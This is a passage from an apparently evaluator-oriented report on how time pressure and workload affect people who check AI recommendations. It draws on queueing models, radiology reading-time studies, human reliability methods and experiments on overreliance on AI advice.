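Tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the team can supply C hours of human attention per hour. The three reviewers supply 2.5. For each task that goes through the AI, a reviewer spends a time r checking the draft. With probability p(r), from the formula given earlier, an error remains and the task comes back later as rework, which takes another μ hours on average. The mean human time per task is therefore

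m = r + p(r)μ

The team's load is the share of its capacity that this work uses up:

ρ = λm/C

If ρ is 1 or more, the queue keeps growing. If it is less than 1, the average wait before someone starts on a task is

W = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²)/2] × (m/C)

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) measures congestion and rises steeply near full load. It is 1 at 50% load, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The middle factor measures how much tasks differ, where c² is the variance of the human time per task divided by the square of its mean. The last factor is the average time the team needs to clear one task.

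Here is what this does to the three reviewers at 300 items an hour, if c² is 1 and no errors come back:

| Time spent on each item | Load | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 50% | 1 | 6 seconds |
| 24 seconds | 80% | 4 | 38 seconds |
| 28.5 seconds | 95% | 19 | 3.6 minutes |
| 29.7 seconds | 99% | 99 | 20 minutes |

Adding less than six seconds of checking per item raises the wait from 38 seconds to 20 minutes. If decisions are due within a minute or two, these reviewers have about 24 seconds per item, not 30. The waits are long-run averages, so a rush that lasts an hour may end before the queue gets that long.

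Real cases often arrive in bunches, for example after a shift change, and this makes waits longer. The formula assumes that arrivals are independent, so Bartolucci and Vivo adjust it by replacing the 1 in the middle factor with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the waits in the table become about two and a half times as long.

Occasional rework can make tasks wait longer even when AI lowers the average time they take. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand or, with AI, half an hour of review plus a 15% chance of long rework. AI lowers the mean human time to 0.85 hours but makes the time for each task much less predictable. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes by hand to 42 minutes with AI. When the team is busier, the lower mean matters more than the unpredictability, and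 at nine tasks every ten hours the average wait falls from about 5 hours by hand to about 3 with AI.

### Why reviewers under pressure check less

Each second a reviewer spends on one item delays all the items behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call the cost of that delay θ. Suppose that a reviewer glances at a draft and judges that it has a probability π of being wrong, that an escaped error costs L, and that checking removes the remaining risk at rate k. The reviewer minimises the cost of the delay plus the expected cost of an escaped error:

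θr + Lπ exp(−kr)

The first moment of checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of kLπ per second. If this is less than θ, the check costs more than it saves. So the reviewer checks only drafts whose risk is above

π* = θ/(kL)

and spends (1/k) ln(kLπ/θ) on each of them.

For example, if k is 0.02 per second, an escaped error costs 100 units and each second of delay costs 0.1 units, then the threshold is 5% and a draft with a 20% risk of error gets 69 seconds of checking. If congestion doubles the cost of delay, the threshold rises to 10% and the same draft gets 35 seconds. The checking time for a draft with an 8% risk falls from 24 seconds to zero.

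As load rises, the delay added by each extra second of checking grows even faster than the waiting time. With arrivals and variability held fixed, this added delay is 16 times as large at 95% load as at 80%. Reviewers can bring the load back down by checking less, so the final effect is smaller. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, when risky drafts become more common, reviewers raise the risk threshold for checking from about 11% to 33% and stop checking many medium-risk drafts.

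This behaviour is rational only in the sense that it minimises the combined harm from delay and error. Reviewers can behave this way without being lazy or trusting the AI too much, so telling them to be more careful may have little effect. It minimises harm only if they can judge the risk well at a glance. If the AI's errors look plausible, reviewers will skip the drafts they should check. If the cases can wait overnight without harm, reviewers have no reason to hurry.

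### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team with more work than it can handle by hand needs the AI to reduce the total human time per task, so checking the output and doing the expected rework must together take less time than doing the task by hand.

Suppose 100 cases an hour reach the three reviewers, and each takes two minutes by hand. That is 200 minutes of work each hour for a team with 150 minutes available. An AI drafts the answers, 20% of which are wrong, and each error the reviewers miss takes the team ten minutes later. If they check each draft for 45 seconds and k is 0.04 per second, about 3% of the AI-drafted cases come back, and the average one takes 65 seconds in total. The team can keep up if it sends at least 55% of cases through the AI and does the rest by hand.

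Suppose the reviewers cut the check to 10 seconds to save time. About 13% of cases come back, the average time per case rises to 90 seconds, and the team is overloaded again, even though every case goes through the AI. An evaluator who timed only the first pass would record a large improvement.

This result depends on who fixes the errors. If the errors go to another department or to the patient, the reviewers' queue stays short and the AI appears to save more time than it does. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following cases after handover and linking any later correction to the original decision.

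These results come from a model rather than measurements. The waiting-time formula is a standard result that is exact under its assumptions, but Bartolucci and Vivo treat the whole team as one pool of attention. The review threshold is a prediction about people who weigh trade-offs perfectly. An evaluator can look for the same pattern in real logs by comparing the time per case when the queue is short and when it is long. If reviewers take equally long in both cases, the threshold result describes that team poorly, and late decisions are probably the bigger worry.

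### What chest X-ray logs show

Two studies of hospital logs in South Korea found that versions of the same AI product had different effects on reading time, so we can't assume that AI shortens every reading by a fixed amount. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,113 readings with AI at three health-screening centres with 3,284 from the previous year. The median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds. Radiologists had to open the AI's result as a second image, and the AI flagged about 20% of the X-rays, while the radiologists reported abnormalities in only 11%.

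Kim and colleagues also report that AI added 0.2 seconds to normal readings and cut 0.2 seconds from abnormal ones. These figures seem inconsistent with a five-second rise in the median, since about nine in ten images were normal. They look like coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that normal readings became about 22% longer and abnormal ones about 15% shorter.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared how long 11 radiologists at one hospital took to read X-rays with and without the AI's results, which were shown in alternate months. Over 18,680 X-rays, the mean reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. The whole reduction came from images on which the AI found no abnormality, where the mean fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. On images with a flagged abnormality, the mean barely differed,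 at 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without.

So the time fell only when the radiologist's remaining job was to find anything the AI had missed. The 2.2 seconds no longer spent may have been unnecessary searching or a chance to catch an omission. Shin and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show which.

The two studies differ in too many ways for us to be confident why they disagree. Shin and colleagues used a newer version that detected more kinds of abnormality, and their radiologists had used the AI for more than a year. Those radiologists also saw the AI's scores in the worklist and could have picked easier cases. That may be why 37% of images had a flagged abnormality in the months with AI, compared with 45% in the months without. The comparison by Kim and colleagues is weaker because nine months separated the two periods, and other things may have changed.

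Both studies removed long readings because they assumed the radiologist had probably been interrupted. Kim and colleagues dropped readings over 120 seconds, and Shin and colleagues dropped those over 51 seconds, which were 12% of the total. A difficult X-ray can easily take a minute, so a cut-off like this removes real work along with interruptions. If AI makes a few hard cases take much longer, the analysis won't show it. Observing radiologists directly for a few shifts would show how many long readings were interrupted.

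The wider evidence is just as mixed. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) found that 67% of the 33 studies that measured task times reported a reduction, but its three pooled analyses, covering 12 studies, showed no significant effect. Evaluators should therefore time the system in the workplace where it will be used rather than rely on a percentage from the literature.

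### Forecasting the tempo before deployment

Today's logs record work done without the AI, so the simplest way to estimate the new workload is to run the AI on live cases with its output hidden from staff and count the recommendations it would have sent them. The settings must match those planned for real use, because a more sensitive system produces more flags to check. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study in Britain's National Health Service, one radiologist who questioned the AI's flags every time guessed that this might mean reporting 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500.

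The AI can also create work later in the process, which takes up reviewers' time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if a breast-screening programme recalled 5.5% of women instead of 3.2%, the extra work would exceed the time saved by replacing one of its two readers with AI. That margin is narrow, although current trials suggest little or no rise in recalls.

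AI can also increase the number of cases people submit. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito argues that where anyone can submit, volume can grow by a percentage each year while reviewing capacity grows by a fixed amount, so volume eventually exceeds capacity. If volume grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years. The growth rates are assumptions, and Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, where the institution controls the caseload.

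Automated checks save people time only on the checking that software can do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models this by assuming that the amount of checking people can do is fixed. If software can do 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, 60% of the output gets checked. If the volume of output doubles, the share checked falls to 40%.

Managers may also raise targets. *Radiologist burnout* describes growing pressure on American radiologists to do more as the payment for each study falls. The business case for the AI is therefore worth reading closely. If the plan is for the same three reviewers to handle 900 items an hour instead of 300, they will have 10 seconds or less to check each one, even if the safety documents call for careful review. There is some evidence that time allowances affect the work. In research that Naito cites, patent examiners whose promotions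 gave them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The evaluator can combine these possibilities in a few scenarios. For the team of three:

| Scenario | Items an hour | Seconds per item at full load | Seconds per item at 80% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume stays the same | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| AI raises volume by half | 450 | 20 | 16 |
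| Volume rises by half and one reviewer leaves | 450 | 13 | 11 |
| Managers set a target of 900 | 900 | 10 | 8 |

The times at 80% load are the better guide for decisions that can't wait long. If nobody can say which scenario is most likely, a test at 8, 16 and 24 seconds would cover most of them and show how quickly joint error rises as checking time falls. The organisation could then set a maximum number of items per reviewer before launch, while it can still change the staffing plan.

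## How human error rates change with the time available

Far more research covers how time pressure affects people working alone than how it affects people checking an AI. The research on people working alone gives a rough first estimate of how error rates in checking change with the time available. It is rough because most participants had to find an answer themselves, and some had hours to do it.

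### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People tend to make more errors when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it as apparently inescapable in insects, rodents and primates. According to *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making*, researchers have even observed it in slime mould.

The usual explanation for why people make fewer errors when they take longer is that evidence builds up gradually. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Blohm and Dorris, 2014) reviews models in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total for one option reaches a threshold, and then chooses that option. A radiologist with a low threshold calls a spot harmless after a glance. With a high threshold, the same radiologist looks for longer, and a misleading first impression has less influence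 on the result.

The simplest version has two options. Suppose the evidence favours the right one by v units per second on average, and random noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1 unit after one second. The person decides when the total favours either option by a units. Then

chance of error = 1/[1 + exp(2av)]

average time = (a/v) tanh(av)

If v is 0.2 and the threshold a is 6, the person gets 8% of cases wrong and takes 25 seconds on average. If the threshold drops to 3, the average time falls to 8 seconds and the error rate rises to 23%.

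A deadline creates a different problem, because the total may not have reached the threshold when time runs out. With the same v and a limit of 20 seconds, the result depends on what the person does about the limit:

| What the person does | Wrong but on time | Late | Wrong or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the threshold to 3 | 21.8% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Keeps the threshold at 6 | 4.2% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
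| Keeps the threshold at 6, but at 20 seconds picks whichever option is ahead | 18.7% | 0% | 18.7% |

Only 8% of the on-time decisions by the person in the second row are wrong, so an evaluator who left out late decisions would rank this person first, although more than half of the cases end badly. The person in the first row gives up too early on cases that needed the full 20 seconds. Telling people to hurry may make them behave like the person in the first row, while a visible countdown and an instruction to answer before it ends would probably bring them closer to the third.

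Real people can change more than their threshold. *The samplr package* cites an analysis in which the threshold accounts for most of the trade-off, with smaller contributions from how long people spend on things other than deciding and how fast they gain evidence. Psychologists developed these models for simple choices, so the numbers above illustrate the logic and shouldn't be read as a forecast for radiologists.

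### Clinicians searching for an answer

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) examines how time pressure affects a harder task. The 109 participants (85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses) answered the same 16 clinical questions twice. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy. Participants answered first from their own knowledge, in 34 seconds on average, and then with a search engine that covered 733,138 medical articles.

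In the second round, each question had a search limit of three, six or nine minutes. The researchers chose these limits because people in an earlier study had taken about six minutes per question, give or take three. Every participant worked under all three limits, which the researchers randomly assigned to questions. After each question, participants rated whether they had had enough time, and the researchers converted the ratings into three levels of time pressure.

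| Time pressure that participants reported | Number of answers | Right before searching | Right after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 580 | 30.7% | 41.0% |
| Medium | 475 | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| Low | 598 | 36.1% | 64.7% |

Searching raised the share of right answers by 28.6 percentage points under low pressure and 10.3 under high pressure. The abstract gives 32% and 6%, which do not match the table. Participants who reported high pressure were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. If something similar happens when people check an AI, having less time could lead them to override more of its right answers as well as catch fewer of its wrong ones.

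The three rows group answers by the time pressure people reported, not by the limits of three, six and nine minutes. Someone who finds a clear answer in two minutes will report plenty of time under any of the limits, and a hard question can make nine minutes feel short. So low pressure may have led to right answers, right answers may have led people to report low pressure, or easy questions may have caused both. The experiment assigned the limits at random, so comparing right answers by limit would give a much better estimate of the effect of time. Van der Vegt and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could do this. Until then, none of the three percentages can serve as a point on a checking curve, because the table doesn't show how many minutes each one corresponds to.

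The experiment also had more ordinary weaknesses. Participants worked unsupervised on their own computers and could have asked a colleague. Most questions had three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "conflicting evidence"), so the 31% to 36% they got right before searching is about what guessing would produce. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning about tools that take time to use, because people who felt rushed got much less out of the same search engine.

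### Radiologists reading at double speed

In a pilot study by Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), five radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and on another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. Each radiologist received a random selection of scans. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

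Because the researchers set the speed and assigned the scans at random, this is better evidence about cause than the clinical search results. Making these radiologists go faster probably made them miss more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the increase runs from 3 to 30 percentage points, and even that treats the 120 readings as independent when they came from only five people. The radiologists also had little chance to adapt to the new pace, so the experiment can't show how they would do after a month.

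In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin have a similar concern about the whole field. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they accept small studies as pilots but object to generalising from them to all radiologists.

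By contrast, a retrospective study of ordinary hospital work by Lazic, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, found no significant difference in reporting time between scans whose reports contained a discrepancy and control scans. The 27 CT scans with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls took 25.0. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

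This is consistent with the pilot study. Difficult scans take longer and also cause more errors, so comparing different scans can hide any harm from hurrying. An evaluator who looks for the checking curve in event logs will face the same problem. If people spend the most time on the cases they find hardest, longer checks may go with more errors in the logs, even if every extra second of checking helps.

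### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The largest study, which Naito cites, covers a much slower task. It looks at examiners at the US Patent Office, who get fewer hours per application with each promotion. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) reports that the allowance for artificial intelligence applications falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

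Frakes and Wasserman analysed 1.4 million patent applications and about 9,000 examiners. They followed individual examiners through their promotions, so differences in leniency between examiners could not produce the result. As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The estimate depends on how the analysis separates the effect of promotion from that of experience. The average grant rate was 68%, so even a 9-point rise is substantial.

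Examiners also appear to have searched less. The share of earlier patents and publications in the file that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points. Examiners made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

The evidence that time caused these changes is fairly strong for a study without an experiment. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners shouldn't get systematically better ones. Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then tended to drift down while they stayed at the same grade. If examiners became more lenient with age, the rate should have kept rising. The later fall also suggests that people learn to work with less time, in which case a test on the first day of a faster schedule would overstate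 the lasting harm.

Promotion also gives examiners more authority. They can approve some decisions alone partway through GS-13, and gain full authority at GS-14, so they might have granted more because their work was reviewed less. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) respond that grants also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no new authority, and that examiners who were just putting in less effort would have little reason to cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection. But supervisors could have relaxed their review informally, and Frakes and Wasserman caution that it is very hard to separate experience from promotion, especially at the lower grades.

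It is also unclear how many of the extra patents were errors, because Frakes and Wasserman had no record of the right decision for each application. They used indirect measures, such as whether owners later paid to renew their patents, and found that renewals fell as examiners were promoted. An owner can abandon a valid patent because the product failed, so fewer renewals are better evidence of lower value than of wrong decisions. Some of the extra grants may have gone to inventions that a less hurried examiner would have wrongly rejected.

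### Turning available time into an error probability

Safety engineers often need an error rate for a task that nobody has tested. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating one. The analyst starts with a basic error probability for the type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as the time available, stress and training.

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses, starts with a 1% chance of error for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action such as flipping a switch. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace its numbers back to an older method, THERP, which estimates how likely a control-room crew is to misdiagnose an abnormal event in a given time. For diagnosis at a reactor running at power, the 2005 version uses these multipliers:

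| Time available in SPAR-H | Matching time in THERP | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | None (failure is certain) | 100% |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The probability that a crew gets the diagnosis wrong falls tenfold between 20 and 30 minutes, so a crew that loses 10 of its 30 minutes becomes ten times as likely to make that error. The next tenfold fall takes another half hour, so no checking curve with a single rate k fits these figures.

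HEART, a method that several industries use, treats time pressure as a matter of degree. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, put its effect at about 11 times the basic error probability, compared with 1.4 times for boredom. The 11 is a maximum, and the analyst decides how much of it applies. If B is the basic probability, M the maximum multiplier and w the share that applies, the result is

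P = B × [(M − 1)w + 1]

Suppose a pharmacist makes errors in 2% of prescription checks under good conditions. If one analyst judges that 40% of the full time-pressure effect applies, the multiplier is 10 × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability rises to 10%. A second analyst who puts the share at 80% gets a multiplier of 9 and an error probability of 18%. When several adverse conditions apply, the analyst multiplies their multipliers together. Adding distraction at half its maximum effect, which Bell and Williams put at 4, would multiply the first analyst's 10% by 2.5, giving 25%.

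The pharmacist's estimated error probability nearly doubled because two analysts disagreed about one judgment. The multipliers also depend on judgment, which SPAR-H's developers used to match control-room tasks to levels and to fill gaps where THERP had no suitable value. The 1995 version had no level between adequate and inadequate time, so in a low-stress situation the estimate jumped from 1% to certain failure. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply as the method assumes and may overlap. For example, an analyst who marks down a hurried crew for both time and stress may count the same problem twice.

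HEART has a broader basis. Bell and Williams argue that it applies beyond nuclear plants, and they searched about 25,000 papers for evidence. Only 180 met their criteria, an average of fewer than five for each of HEART's 38 conditions. They concluded that 32 of the original conditions and multipliers were still fit for purpose, but this includes cases where they found no new evidence either way. They also used expert judgment to choose a worst-case multiplier from the scattered results. Williams created HEART and his company helped pay for the review, so an independent check would be useful.

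Large multipliers also stop making sense when errors are already common. Multiplying the 10% miss rate from the radiology pilot by 11 gives 110%. The miss rate actually rose by a factor of 2.7 when speed doubled. HEART and SPAR-H are therefore better suited to comparing two designs for a job in which errors are rare than to predicting how often a busy radiologist will miss something.

Neither multiplier separates wrong decisions from late ones. IDHEAS, a later NRC method for nuclear plants, includes a model of uncertainty about time. An evaluator can apply the same idea with simple arithmetic. If people need more time than they have in 10% of cases, and get 5% of the remaining decisions wrong, then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, of all decisions are wrong or late.

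### Using these figures for AI advice

A person who checks an AI's recommendation starts with a proposed answer, while most people in these studies started with none. The threshold model gives some idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the advice works like a head start, so that the total favours the AI's answer by 3 units before the person looks at the case. v is still 0.2, and the threshold is 6 for a careful person and 4 for a hurried one.

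| | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without advice | 8% | 17% |
| Share of wrong advice that the person corrects | 70% | 34% |
| Share of right advice that the person overrides | 1.9% | 2.1% |

An evaluator who used error rates measured without advice would expect the hurried person to correct 83% of the AI's errors, but the real figure in this example is 34%. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, the joint error rate is 3.3% with careful checking and 5.3% with hurried checking, so hurried checking is slightly worse than accepting every AI answer.

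The size of the head start is invented, and some systems might have the opposite effect. If the software displays its evidence clearly, as system B did in the earlier example, the person gains evidence faster (v rises), which could outweigh the head start. Only experiments with AI advice can show which effect is larger for a given system. In the model, the person also gains evidence equally fast whether the AI is right or wrong, which is too optimistic when people and AI find the same cases hard.

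Patent examination is probably the closest of these tasks to checking an AI. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it must grant it. A clinician who finds nothing wrong with a recommendation will usually accept it too. Rejecting takes more work than accepting in both jobs, so a shortage of time should push people towards accepting. The AI's users would then correct wrong advice less often, but they might also override correct advice less often. We can't determine the balance between these effects from the patent data, and an examiner's behaviour over ten hours is weak evidence of what a radiologist would do in ten seconds.

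Results from unaided work transfer better to judgment-first systems, which show the AI's advice only after the person has made an initial decision. The person makes that decision unaided, so the usual speed-accuracy trade-off applies. It also takes up part of the time limit, leaving less time to compare the person's answer with the AI's. Unaided results also matter for advice-first systems, because they show how people perform without AI. If radiologists working alone at double speed have major misses in about a quarter of their cases, a hurried radiologist with an imperfect AI may still be the better option.

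## What experiments show when people use AI advice under time pressure

Most experiments since 2020 suggest that people correct less of an AI's wrong advice when they have less time, as we would expect if the advice works like a head start, though several of the effects are small or uncertain. Some of these experiments also found that AI advice reduces the harm from hurrying, so more overreliance doesn't always mean a worse result.

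### Catching wrong advice in 10 to 25 seconds

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) provides two points on a checking curve. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more students with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and couldn't move on early. The order of the blocks was random.

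For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to create seeded errors, which are cases with known wrong advice used to measure whether people catch it. Participants rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who rejected wrong advice got the right answer, so these percentages directly estimate d(10) and d(25).

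A checking curve with a ceiling of 0.71 and a k of 0.11 per second passes through both points. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two points, so this fit doesn't confirm the curve's shape. The data are also limited, because each person saw only two seeded errors at each time limit. The 95% interval for the trend runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so 15 extra seconds could add anywhere from about 2 to 27 points.

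The seeded errors were probably easier to catch than the AI's own. The advice was right for 58% of the 36 students, so the AI made seven errors besides the seeded ones. On the 28 students whose predictions were unaltered, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every time limit, or about three times each. Even if all of those disagreements had been about the AI's seven errors, people would have caught only about 40% of those errors. The seeded errors were correct predictions that the researchers had reversed, so the facts in those cases were clear enough for the AI to have got them right. An AI's own errors are more likely to be on cases that would mislead a person too.

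The second experiment had 479 participants. This time the AI had seven facts about each student and the participants had ten, so they had information it lacked. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds got 61.8% right. People who saw the AI's wrong prediction got 36.4% right with 18 seconds and 37.5% with 25, so the extra seven seconds made almost no difference. With 25 seconds, seeing the wrong prediction lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

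Another group also had 25 seconds for the same cases, but saw a label marking the AI's confidence as low. They got 43.8% right, so the label raised accuracy by about six points for people who already had 25 seconds. Total accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without the AI, so the totals don't show these differences.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. A more transparent display, which gave more information about the advice, improved accuracy but did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by time pressure.

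The checking curve predicts a similar result for software that displays its evidence. In the earlier invented example, users of system A, which is slow to check, would catch 19% of its errors in 12 seconds and 35% in 25. Users of system B, which displays its evidence clearly, would catch 63% and 83%. B's users do far better at both speeds, but having less time lowers their catch rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 16 for A's users. A clear display can be well worth having even if people still miss more errors when they hurry.

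### More overreliance, nearly the same score

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, provides the most informative comparison of people with and without AI. Online participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using symptoms and a set of rules on the screen. The best medicine earned 1 point, a correct but weaker one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a short explanation that participants could check against the rules.

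In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, and the others had one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

| Help from the AI | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | | | 86 | 44 |
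| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Judgment-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. When the advice came first, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points under the timer, but the average score fell by only 0.03. These figures are compatible because only 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, so people accepted about 7 more bad recommendations per 100 puzzles. If half of those were second-best medicines, and everyone would otherwise have found the best one, the score would fall by about 0.05. The actual loss was smaller, perhaps because some people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

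People without the AI lost 0.15. The AI's benefit therefore grew from 0.11 without the timer to 0.23 with it, even though people checked its advice less well. An evaluator who looked only at overreliance would conclude that the system gets worse under pressure, while comparing people with and without the AI suggests that it gets more useful. Both conclusions fit the results, but the second is less certain than the table suggests. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the two losses is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

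The timer was also fairly lenient. People could keep working after it reached zero, and when the advice came first, they took 41 seconds on average. The experiment measured what people do when they feel hurried, so it can't show what happens when they don't have time to read the rules at all.

Some people overrelied much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they overrelied. The group that overrelied less scored better than both the AI alone and people working without it, with or without the timer. Under the timer, the group that overrelied more beat people without the AI but did not significantly beat the AI alone. Personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict which group someone would be in. If all three reviewers on a small team overrely heavily, their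 joint error could be much higher than the average from a trial.

How often people see advice may matter too. Another group in the same experiment got advice first on some puzzles, advice after their own answer on others, and none on the rest. On the advice-first puzzles without the timer, this group overrelied on the advice more than people who always got it first, but with the timer there was no such difference.

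### Habits that outlast the pressure

In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. When people saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Scores without the AI were nearly the same in both conditions, at 0.58 and 0.59.

The likely reason is that people carried their habits from one shift to the next. Those who began without a timer worked slowly in that first shift, but after a shift with the timer, they kept working fast without it. This is why the researchers ran the second experiment, with separate groups.

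An experiment in which the same people work both with and without time pressure can understate the effect of pressure. Several studies in this field have that design, including the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues and the first student-prediction experiment. In the student-prediction experiment, however, people had to wait for the full time on every case, so they had less to gain from rushing.

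If staff react the same way, they may also check less in the quiet hours after a busy one. The capacity calculation would then overstate how many errors they catch on a quiet afternoon with 45 seconds per item, because they might still be working at the 10-second pace. This is speculative, since the sessions lasted 20 minutes and the participants had never done the task before.

### Showing the advice before or after the person decides

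*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 luggage-screening study in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In one experiment, the software gave its advice before the inspection, and people performed worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had the software. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and only people without the software performed worse under the shorter limit.

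The judgment-first order therefore seemed to protect people from the effects of hurrying. The evidence is indirect, because each order was tested in a separate experiment and people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. In both experiments, at either speed, people using the software mostly did worse than the software alone, so they would usually have done better by accepting all of its advice.

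Salatino and colleagues cite this study and emphasise that people accepted many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Both descriptions could be accurate, since hurried people can ignore some of the right advice and still accept much of the wrong advice.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to answer a spatial reasoning or counting question alone and how long they had to give a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of having longer for the first answer depended on the task.

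This seems to contradict the first student-prediction experiment, where people with more time followed the AI's wrong advice less. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, point out that anchoring could explain both results. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one has in mind. People with less time stayed closer to the first answer, which was the AI's in the student-prediction task and their own in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

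Anchoring can be rational. Rastogi and colleagues treat it as a trade-off in which moving away from the first answer takes effort, so people stop once they reach one that is good enough, and they stop sooner when they have less time.

If the anchoring explanation is right, hurried people who see the AI's advice first accept more of its errors, while those who answer before seeing it keep more of their own errors, even when the AI is right. Which is worse depends mainly on who is more accurate. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then the AI is right and the person wrong in 19% of cases, and the reverse is true in 4%, so a person who sticks with their first answer would make far more errors than they avoid.

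The logic puzzle results only partly fit the anchoring explanation. Overreliance rose sharply when people saw the advice first, as anchoring predicts. It should have fallen when people answered before seeing the advice, but it rose from 36% to 44%, which may be due to chance. The timer also rushed people's first answers, so they may have been less confident in them when the AI disagreed. A better test would set the same time limits for both orders and report results for right and wrong advice separately.

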